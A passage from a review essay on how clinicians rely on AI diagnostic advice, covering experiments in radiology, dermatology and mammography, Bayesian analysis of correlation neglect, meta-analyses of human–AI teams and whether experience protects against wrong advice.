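Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, came to have similar doubts about experiments after running one. Ecological validity is the degree to which findings reflect real conditions. The researchers asked ten dental specialists to classify photographs of mouth lesions as cancers, ulcers or injuries, first alone and then with AI advice. One version of the software showed all the AI's information at once, and the other revealed it in stages to encourage reflection and reduce over-reliance. The average weight of advice was slightly higher with the staged version (0.14 versus 0.10), the opposite of what the designers intended, but ten people are too few to establish a difference that small. The researchers learned more from the participants' comments on the experiment.

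One problem was that participants had to diagnose one lesion after another, whereas in practice they would consult an AI occasionally, mainly for difficult cases. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that long, uninterrupted runs of decisions make people complacent. If so, laboratory experiments themselves cause some of the over-reliance that researchers observe in them.

The photographs also left out most of what a dentist would know about the patient. A senior clinician said that they would normally consider the patient's age and whether the patient smoked or wore braces. This omission could distort measures of reliance in particular, because clinicians often recognise wrong advice by using knowledge that the AI lacks. An experiment that withholds this knowledge may make clinicians look worse at recognising wrong advice than they are.

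Participants also judged quality by more than the accuracy score, considering how confident they were and how much harm a mistake would do. Mistaking a cancer for an ulcer is usually much worse than the reverse, but the accuracy score counts each as one error. This is the easiest of the three problems to fix, because the method of Guo and colleagues can already penalize some errors more than others.

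Turchi and colleagues suggest showing participants the patient's age, smoking history and other details even if the AI can't use them. A researcher could do that and still measure reliance. Their criticisms, like several in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, are therefore better reasons to improve the experiments than to stop measuring reliance.

### Why reliance still needs measuring

Wrong advice can harm patients, so someone needs to check whether clinicians catch it. A wrong diagnosis may lead to a test that corrects it, as the critics say, but this is much more likely after a false alarm than after false reassurance. If software calls a melanoma benign and the doctor agrees, the patient may go home without a biopsy, and perhaps nobody will notice the mistake later. RSR measures this danger directly because it tracks how often clinicians resist wrong advice.

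Unplanned benefits don't remove the danger either. An explanation can help a doctor talk to a patient, but a clear and persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis could make matters worse. A hospital would need to know about both effects before deciding whether to keep the tool.

The critics don't dispute this, so the disagreement is smaller than the word "trap" suggests. Sivaraman and colleagues say researchers should keep using trust and reliance measures where they fit, in experiments that resemble the clinician's wider work. For example, radiologists could write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a label.

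Partial reliance can also be measured. Weight of advice already measures it when the answer is a number, and the randomised experiment on sepsis treatment measured it for combinations of drugs and fluids by recording how far each plan was from the AI's. Campagner et al. (2026) developed measures of the AI's influence that go beyond agreement and applied them to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' decisions aligned with the AI's up to 81 per cent of the time, but appropriate reliance and influence varied, so high agreement did not reliably indicate what the AI had contributed.

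Other researchers want to give reliance measures a larger role. *Calibrating Reliance* proposes appropriate reliance as a standard measure for developing second-opinion systems, training clinicians and evaluating products for regulators. This seems reasonable for a tool that offers second opinions. Applying the result more widely would be risky, because clinicians who handle a model's advice well in a quiet reading room may handle it badly when the same model sends alerts to a busy ward. Sivaraman and colleagues warn against this kind of generalisation.

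### Trust as a property of reliance

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (*Minds and Machines*), defends reliance on philosophical grounds, treating it as the basic relation and trust as a property that it has to a greater or lesser degree. In this account, trust is higher when a person puts less effort into monitoring the AI or is more confident that it will succeed. Philosophers more commonly describe trust as reliance plus something extra, such as a belief in the other party's goodwill, and they disagree about whether anyone can have that attitude towards a machine.

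Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to look for signs of COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob and his colleagues all rely on the AI appropriately, but Bob also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and asks an engineer to build him a special interface. His reliance is therefore much less efficient than theirs, which Ferrario describes as a lower level of trust. Ferrario argues that reliance should ideally be appropriate, efficient and based on the tool's actual capabilities.

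This account covers the time clinicians spend checking the AI, which RAIR and RSR leave out. Two clinicians can have identical scores even if one spends ten times as long checking. The account also suggests an experiment in which researchers add a feature, such as an explanation, and see whether clinicians rely on the AI more appropriately over time while checking it less.

A nurse with too many patients may skip the checks for lack of time, and anyone who inferred trust from monitoring alone would conclude that the nurse trusted the tool. Ferrario's second ingredient, confidence, could distinguish this nurse from one who skips the checks out of trust, but researchers would then have to measure an attitude again, which the move to reliance was partly meant to avoid. Lee and See's distinction between trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour handles this example more simply.

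The argument also doesn't answer the critics' point about partial reliance. Ferrario concedes that Bob's choice between the AI's diagnosis and his own may look oversimplified, but says it fairly describes several real interactions. It may fit reading X-rays for one disease, but it did not fit most of the intensive care clinicians who negotiated. Ferrario also notes that nobody has yet systematically tested the quantitative account of trust.

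### Evidence that would decide between the sides

The dispute is largely about whether reliance scores predict good care. An experiment could test this by having clinicians treat simulated patients over several hours, with some of the AI's advice deliberately wrong. Besides accepting or rejecting the advice, clinicians could order tests, call a colleague or change their minds. Researchers would calculate RAIR and RSR from the clinicians' first decisions and then judge the care each patient finally received. If clinicians with low RSR also gave worse care, the existing measures would be adequate substitutes for measuring care directly. If later tests corrected most of the errors in time, the critics would be right that the scores exaggerate the harm.

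A comparison of several tools would be even more useful, because hospitals must choose between them. Researchers could rank the tools by reliance scores from a standard experiment, then by their effect on patients in working hospitals. Similar rankings would justify using the experiment to choose a tool. But the tool that helped patients most might have mediocre reliance scores, perhaps because it helped by prompting doctors to reassess patients or by improving communication within teams. A hospital that chose by reliance scores would then buy the wrong tool.

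Whether reliance scores predict good care may well depend on the task. They are most likely to do so when the advice is a single label, the correct answer is available later and the clinician acts on the label straight away, as when deciding whether to biopsy a mole. They are least likely to in cases like those in the sepsis studies, where several treatments may be reasonable and doctors revise their plans every few hours.

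## Does a more accurate tool lead to better decisions?

Experiments suggest that more accurate tools can lead to better decisions, but don't always. People usually decide better with AI advice than without it, and on average they gain more when the AI is more accurate than they are. But they often do worse than the AI alone, and in one large experiment, an AI that outperformed most of the radiologists who used it did not improve their average performance.

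### An accurate AI that did not help on average

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, and the rest worked for a hospital group in Vietnam. For each X-ray, the radiologists estimated the probability that a finding was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The two broad findings in the main analysis are cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

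The researchers showed radiologists the X-ray alone, with an AI's predicted probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and uses only the image, so the history gave radiologists information that the AI lacked.

The experiment had three versions. In the largest, 159 radiologists read X-rays from different patients in each condition. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget what the AI had predicted. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The two smaller versions let the researchers compare a radiologist's readings of the same X-ray with and without AI.

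Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors tend to order further tests only when something already looks wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York to read every case, and counted a finding as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50 per cent. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those specialists, so a radiologist who noticed something all five had missed would score as less accurate. The results were similar under several other standards, including one that excluded cases on which the specialists were almost evenly divided.

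The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than that of 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18 per cent closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the specialists' standard. Clinical history reduced the average gap from that standard by 4 per cent. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own reading reached an AUROC of 0.88, so the radiologists' readings added useful information. Even so, most radiologists would have matched the specialists better by copying the AI.

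The average combines effects in opposite directions. Radiologists did better with AI when it gave a probability close to zero, and worse when it gave one in the middle of the range. Those who were unsure also did better with AI, while those already confident that a finding was absent did worse. Yu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found more benefit where the AI's error was lower. Very few X-rays received a prediction above 80 per cent, so the experiment provides much more evidence about the effect of very low probabilities than of very high ones.

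### How the radiologists weighed the advice

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian, someone who knows how reliable each source of information is and how much the sources overlap. Extra information can't make this person's decisions worse on average, because they can always ignore it. Uncertain AI predictions did make the radiologists' decisions worse, which shows that the radiologists were incorrectly combining the AI's information with their own.

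The researchers' model works with odds. A probability of 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal Bayesian multiplies their own odds by this ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the model then attaches a weight to each part:

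log [p(ω=1 | A, H) ÷ p(ω=0 | A, H)] = b × log [π(A | ω=1, s) ÷ π(A | ω=0, s)] + d × log [π(ω=1 | H) ÷ π(ω=0 | H)]

Here ω is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. A is the AI's prediction, and H is everything the radiologist has learned about the case without it. The radiologist's belief is p, and the correct probabilities are π. The weights b and d apply to the AI's information and the radiologist's own, respectively. Finally, s is whatever part of H the radiologist takes into account when judging how much the AI's prediction adds.

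For the ideal Bayesian, b and d both equal 1 and s equals H. Radiologists can depart from this by giving the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (b smaller than d), which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect, or too much (b larger than d), which is their narrower meaning of automation bias. Radiologists can also leave s empty, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both come partly from the same X-ray.

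Suppose a radiologist's own odds are 4 to 1 and the AI's prediction, taken by itself, has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the prediction were independent of the radiologist's evidence, the new odds would be 12 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. But suppose the AI is responding largely to a shadow the radiologist has already noticed. Once the radiologist allows for that, the ratio might be only 1.5. The correct odds are then 6 to 1, or a probability of 86 per cent, and a radiologist who says 92 per cent has counted some of the evidence twice.

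In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists made both mistakes. They gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88, and they ignored the overlap. On the researchers' measure of misfit, this model scored 3, while two models that allowed for overlap scored 29 and 32. With these weights, the radiologist in the example would end up at about 82 per cent, because giving the AI so little weight more than cancels the double-counting.

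These weights are less certain than the results of the randomised comparison. Estimating them requires assuming that radiologists' stated probabilities capture everything they and the AI both took from the X-ray, and the researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. They tested one rival explanation, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise their estimates but not to lower them. This explanation doesn't fit, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent.

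### Why double-counting is worse than under-weighting

A radiologist whose only mistake is to give the AI too little weight still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. In the example, half the correct weight would take them from 80 to 83 per cent instead of 86. If this smaller step changes their decision, the full step would have changed it too, so they waste some of the AI's information but don't make worse decisions on average than they would without it. They can still make the wrong decision for an individual patient, as even an ideal Bayesian sometimes does.

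A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can adjust their estimate too far, or even in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and puts the probability of a finding at 40 per cent. The AI gives a score that is high for X-rays in general and so would normally double the odds. But the score might be low for X-rays with a shadow like this one, in which case it should reduce the odds by a fifth. The estimate should then fall to 35 per cent, but a radiologist who ignores the overlap would raise it to 57. Giving the AI only a quarter of the weight would bring the estimate closer, to 44 per cent, but that is still an increase when the probability should have gone down.

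Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by which of these situations their model predicted.

| Predicted effect of ignoring overlap | Share of readings | Change in gap from the specialists' standard when AI was available |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points smaller |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

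The average effect was close to zero because large gains in a quarter of readings almost exactly cancelled smaller losses in the rest.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what this double-counting, known as correlation neglect, implies for better AI. In their theory, the benefit of AI advice is the value of its new information minus the loss from using the advice badly. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the human already has.

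Suppose a doctor estimates some quantity by averaging ten equally reliable clues. If the expected squared error with one clue is 1, the error with ten is 0.100. An AI averages four clues, three of which the doctor already has. If the doctor treats all four as new, those three count twice and the error rises to 0.102, even though the AI supplied a new clue. Counting every clue once would have reduced the error to 0.091. If a better AI averages eight clues, six of which the doctor has, the overlap is still 75 per cent, but the error falls to 0.093 despite the double-counting.

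When overlap is low, even a weak AI helps. At intermediate levels, an AI does harm until it becomes accurate enough to be useful. When overlap is very high, doctors who double-count the shared information are better off without the AI however good it becomes, so the choice is between letting the doctor or the AI decide alone. Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays about the same as AI improves, as long as the AI keeps drawing on the same kinds of information. A more accurate AI for reading chest X-rays would still mostly give radiologists information from the X-ray, and its accuracy could improve just because it made better use of details they already notice.

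Two independent sources of evidence, by contrast, can together justify more confidence than either does alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each catch 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, but flags from both mean an 83 per cent chance if they rest on unrelated evidence. A hospital choosing between two tools might therefore do better with the less accurate one if that tool uses information the doctors don't have.

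More trust in an accurate AI doesn't always improve decisions. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows that trusting the AI too little can partly compensate for double-counting information that the person and the AI share. The best level of trust therefore depends on how much their information overlaps as well as on the AI's accuracy. In Bennouna's analysis of ChatBench, a dataset from outside medicine, AI raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points although they gave its information only about a quarter of the ideal weight. Correcting that weight would have added about 2.6 points for the stronger of two AI models and almost nothing for the weaker one.

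### Dividing cases between radiologists and AI

If radiologists used the AI's predictions perfectly, hospitals would have no reason to hide them. Agarwal and colleagues took into account how radiologists actually used the predictions and looked for the best way to assign each case, based on the AI's prediction, to a radiologist alone, a radiologist with AI, or the AI alone. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 a patient and tried a range of costs for a missed finding.

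For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100, though a miss presumably costs much more. When the cost is high enough, radiologists should handle 51 per cent of cases and see the AI's prediction in only a few of them. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, radiologists improved with its help but still did worse than the AI alone, and seeing the prediction did not save them time. When the prediction was uncertain, they did better without it. If radiologists were ideal Bayesians, they should work with the AI far more often, though even at $10,000 a miss, about a fifth of cases should go to the AI alone because the radiologist would only agree with it.

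This analysis is not enough to justify letting AI decide cases alone, which goes beyond decision support. The analysis covers one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist reading a real X-ray may notice something nobody asked about. Radiologists would also soon realise that they were receiving only the cases the AI was unsure about, and might read them differently.

Another option is to let the clinician and the AI judge separately and combine their answers by a fixed rule. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of human diagnosticians and AI models did better than groups of only humans or only AI models. Groups of AI models outperformed 85 per cent of the human diagnosticians, but when the AI failed, humans often knew the answer. This confirms that humans and AI can complement each other when no clinician has to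 weigh the AI's advice. But doctors might start to exaggerate their answers if they knew that software would adjust them, a possibility that Agarwal and colleagues leave for future research.

### Whether physicians learn how good a tool is

Clinicians might use a tool better once they have seen how often it is right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice from patients' recoveries that an AI was wrong. They recruited 241 people who said they worked as doctors through an online survey platform and excluded 18 who failed attention checks, leaving 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second.

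Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups. It was moderately effective in the first experiment and useless in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

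| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who received it | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who received it | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" group | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" group | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

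In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from 44 per cent of the patients the AI had labelled "less sensitive". In the second, they concluded that a useless drug worked, especially in the group for which the AI had recommended it. Attitudes to AI made no clear difference. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more closely.

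The physicians' own choices made the mistake harder to spot. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little idea how those patients would do without the drug. They treated fewer of the other patients, so a typical physician would have seen about 19 recoveries in the "highly sensitive" group and 14 in the other. This difference seemed to confirm the AI's labels. Acting on a wrong sepsis alert can also produce evidence that seems to support it.

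That can't explain the second experiment, where the same share of patients recovered with or without treatment in both groups. The physicians may have counted the treated patients who got better, about 16 in one group and eight in the other, without comparing them with the untreated ones. In both experiments, their ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70, the recovery rate among treated patients.

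Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial. The physicians knew nothing about the patients except the AI's label and weren't told whether the AI had been tested, so they may reasonably have assumed that it worked. Most doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiments had no comparison group with labels from a human expert. An earlier study by the same researchers didn't explicitly attribute the labels to AI and found the same pattern in members of the public, so the problem may be with labels in general.

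Still, physicians who received immediate and complete feedback on 60 patients failed to detect that a classification was worthless. Feedback on a ward is usually slower and less complete, which strengthens the case for having the hospital, rather than each clinician, track a tool's performance.

### Results across many experiments

The largest comparisons come from meta-analyses, which pool results from many experiments. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people without it, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the human and the AI was better alone.

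The results depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, working with it raised people's performance by 0.74, but the pair still fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. When the human was better, the pair beat both by 0.46. So people gained from an AI more accurate than themselves, but not as much as they could have. These comparisons are between different experiments, so they don't prove that improving a particular tool would have the same effect on its users.

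Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an earlier study in which an AI was 73 per cent accurate on each of two tasks. People who were 55 per cent accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's accuracy alone. People who were 81 per cent accurate at classifying pictures of birds reached 90 per cent with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. The difference may also arise partly because people who are poor at a task have more chances to change a correct answer to a wrong one than to correct a mistake.

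An article in Medical Economics reports the argument that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to make outcomes worse. According to the article, at least 20 of the 106 experiments were in medicine. The argument describes the average experiment fairly well, but it's risky advice for a hospital because most experiments involve a single well-defined task. The AI may also lose its advantage when its data lack important information about the patient, such as the clinical history in the X-ray experiment.

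In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review with studies of generative AI, such as chatbots. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the proposal to divide the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, so some of the agents' errors may remain.

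Reviews of clinical studies have broadly similar findings. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and concluded that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together rarely achieve everything their combined abilities would allow. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies. Clinicians' sensitivity was 66 per cent without AI and 79 per cent with it, and their specificity was 82 per cent without AI and 87 per cent with it. The overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

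These averages might underestimate what people could achieve with practice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had 30 cases and no practice. Human–AI pairs did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, when they received feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (g = −0.17), but both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them could explain these results.

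Berger and colleagues' more hopeful result doesn't necessarily conflict with the failure to learn in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, because the feedback was different. The correct diagnosis immediately shows whether the AI was right about that patient, but a patient's recovery doesn't show whether the treatment caused it or whether the AI was right to recommend that treatment.

### Newer and more capable AI

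The radiology experiment used one image classifier from 2019, which gave only probabilities. The radiologists' answers could not affect the patients' care. Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings apply to generative AI. A language model can discuss the patient's history and suggest diagnoses the doctor hadn't considered, so it may provide more new information than a second reading of the same X-ray.

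In early trials of language models, access to a capable AI did not always lead to better decisions. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4, a model released in 2023, did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly on its own. In a later trial on managing patients' care, physicians scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

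More recent trials have found larger benefits. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians used a version of GPT customised for collaboration. They scored 9.9 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources when the AI gave the first opinion, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6 per cent of consultations with an AI assistant, compared with 62.3 per cent without it, after statistical adjustment.

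The average benefit across studies is smaller. A meta-analysis co-written by Feuerriegel covered 498 physicians in 15 studies published up to June 2025 and found that language models improved diagnostic accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations. Many of those studies used models that are now well out of date, so current ones may help more.

Even with better models, clinicians still have difficulty combining the model's opinion with their own. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly by themselves and 82.6 per cent with a language model, but they also replaced some of their own correct answers with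 the model's wrong ones.

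## Does clinical experience protect against wrong advice?

In early experiments, wrong AI advice misled experts as well as novices. The experiments still partly support the common expectation among clinicians and researchers that novices gain most from AI advice but follow it too readily, while experienced clinicians gain less but resist its mistakes. A hospital that accepts this view might give a tool mainly to junior staff and count on senior staff to catch its errors. However, later studies of qualified specialists found that years of experience did little to predict who benefited.

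### Early experiments on expertise

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology trainees and 38 general practitioners. Participants chose among seven diagnoses for images of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with help. Accuracy rose from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent when they saw the AI's probability for each diagnosis.

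Less experienced participants gained more, but experience accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in gains (correlation −0.18). The least experienced changed their diagnosis 26 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the experts. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. Experts gained about 13 percentage points when they were unsure and nothing when they were confident, while the least experienced tended to defer to the AI even when they had been confident.

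Tschandl and colleagues then made the AI misleading by switching its probabilities to favour a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis whenever it had favoured the correct one. Among the 155 people in this comparison, a median gain of 9.5 per cent became a median loss of 6.3 per cent, and no level of experience fully protected against the wrong advice. Only 14 of them had more than ten years' experience, so the size of the experts' loss is uncertain. A random wrong diagnosis may also be easier to reject than the plausible mistakes a real system makes.

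In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. The second group often looks at chest X-rays but has less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

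When the advice was wrong, the radiologists made the right diagnosis about half the time, and the other physicians 38 per cent of the time. Among the radiologists, 28 per cent got both of the cases with wrong advice wrong and 28 per cent got both right, compared with 42 per cent and 17 per cent of the other physicians. But the quality of the advice mattered about as much to both groups. Accuracy was roughly 40 percentage points higher with correct advice than with wrong advice among the radiologists, and 38 points among the others. The radiologists also rated advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses.

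Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who got both wrongly advised cases wrong "susceptible", and none of the characteristics they measured predicted who these would be. The physicians may have differed little in susceptibility. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each of these cases right, about a quarter would get both wrong and another quarter both right by luck alone, which is close to what happened. Two cases per person are too few to identify a susceptible doctor.

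Experts had a clearer advantage in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, and the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience level.

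| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misjudged more than half of the mammograms. The 11 inexperienced readers had been interpreting mammograms for an average of five months, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The study therefore compares near-beginners with specialists, and is weaker evidence about the difference between five and 15 years of practice.

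*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found a similar pattern in some other experiments. It included 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Where these studies compared types of user, experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice.

### Differences among qualified radiologists

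Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in a larger group of specialists. They analysed 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 324 patients, covering 15 findings. The data come from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described in the previous section, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's error as the average distance between the probabilities the radiologist gave and those of the five chest specialists who set the standard. They then calculated how this error changed when the radiologist saw the AI's predictions. The change ranged from an increase of 1.3 points on a 100-point scale to a decrease of 1.4, compared with unaided errors of about 6 to 14 points. When radiologists judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the change ranged from an increase of 8.9 points to a decrease of 5.6.

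The researchers tested whether three characteristics explained these differences: more than six years' experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. None predicted who gained, alone or in combination. To test the combination, they built a statistical model using data from half of the radiologists and used it to predict the gains of the other half, then swapped the halves. Radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points on average, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09.

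When the researchers instead sorted the radiologists by their actual gains and corrected for chance, the top half improved by 0.47 points and the bottom half worsened by 0.36. The radiologists therefore differed in how they responded to AI, but their professional backgrounds did not predict those differences. A modest link with experience could still exist, because each of the model's two averages is uncertain by about ±0.3 points.

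The size of the AI's error predicted changes in the radiologists' accuracy much better than their experience did. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' standard, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 17 points, though such large mistakes were rare. For AI errors of the same size, radiologists did worse when the AI overestimated the probability of a finding than when it underestimated it. These patterns did not hold for every finding. The AI may also make its largest mistakes on unusual X-rays, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the advice.

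### A false link between skill and benefit

Years of experience are only a rough guide to skill, so Yu and colleagues also measured skill directly, using each radiologist's error without AI. They found no link between skill and benefit from AI when they measured the two on separate cases. When they used the same cases for both, radiologists seemed to gain about 0.357 points more from AI for every extra point of unaided error.

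The cause was regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good or bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose two equally skilled radiologists each average four mistakes in every 20 cases, and AI makes no difference to either. One is unlucky in the first 20 unaided cases and the other is lucky, but both then perform as expected.

| | Mistakes in first 20 unaided cases | Mistakes in another 20 unaided cases | Mistakes in 20 cases with AI |
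|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Radiologist B | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A researcher who uses the first column to measure both skill and benefit will conclude that A is weak and gained three correct answers from AI, while B is strong and lost three. AI actually helped neither, as the researcher would find by using the first column only for skill and comparing the second and third columns for benefit.

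The problem arises because the benefit is the unaided error minus the error with AI. Bad luck on the unaided cases makes a radiologist look less skilled and also makes the benefit look larger. If AI in fact helps everyone equally, and luck with and without AI is unrelated, the false link has a predictable size:

False coefficient = variation in unaided error due to luck ÷ total variation in unaided error

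The coefficient of 0.357 is corrected for noise in the measure of skill. The uncorrected coefficient was 0.309, which is what the formula gives if luck accounts for about 31 per cent of the differences between radiologists' unaided scores.

With separate cases, the coefficient was still positive but no longer statistically significant. However, the radiologists who performed better without AI generally also performed better with it.

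When a study reports that weaker clinicians gain most from AI, it is easy to mistake regression to the mean for a real benefit. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students worked with a chatbot, found the largest gains among the weakest students. Some of that result could be regression to the mean if the same answers were used to identify the weakest students and to calculate their gains. The students also could not reliably tell when the AI was helping them and when it was misleading them, which regression to the mean does not explain.

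Luck on the test also doesn't explain the skin-lesion results, because Tschandl and colleagues grouped people by years of experience, which luck cannot change. A more likely reason is that experts had less room to improve. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a later study by Gaube and others, radiologists were likewise already so accurate on most cases that advice could add little.

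### Cautious dermatologists

Küper and colleagues recorded clinicians' judgements before showing them the AI's advice, which the chest X-ray and mammography experiments did not do. Each of the 223 dermatologists rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. The researchers told them the AI was 80 per cent accurate and had it give wrong ratings for five of the lesions.

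The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to about 65 per cent, although they would have reached 79 per cent by copying the AI. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a RAIR of 10 per cent. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases, an RSR of 85.6 per cent. They usually rejected wrong advice mainly because they rarely changed their answers, whatever the AI advised.

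The scoring may exaggerate this. A rating counted as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one. A dermatologist who raised their rating of a melanoma from 30 to 55 after seeing the AI's would still be counted as wrong, despite the large change. Even so, the average weight of advice was only about 0.1, meaning that ratings moved about a tenth of the way towards the AI's.

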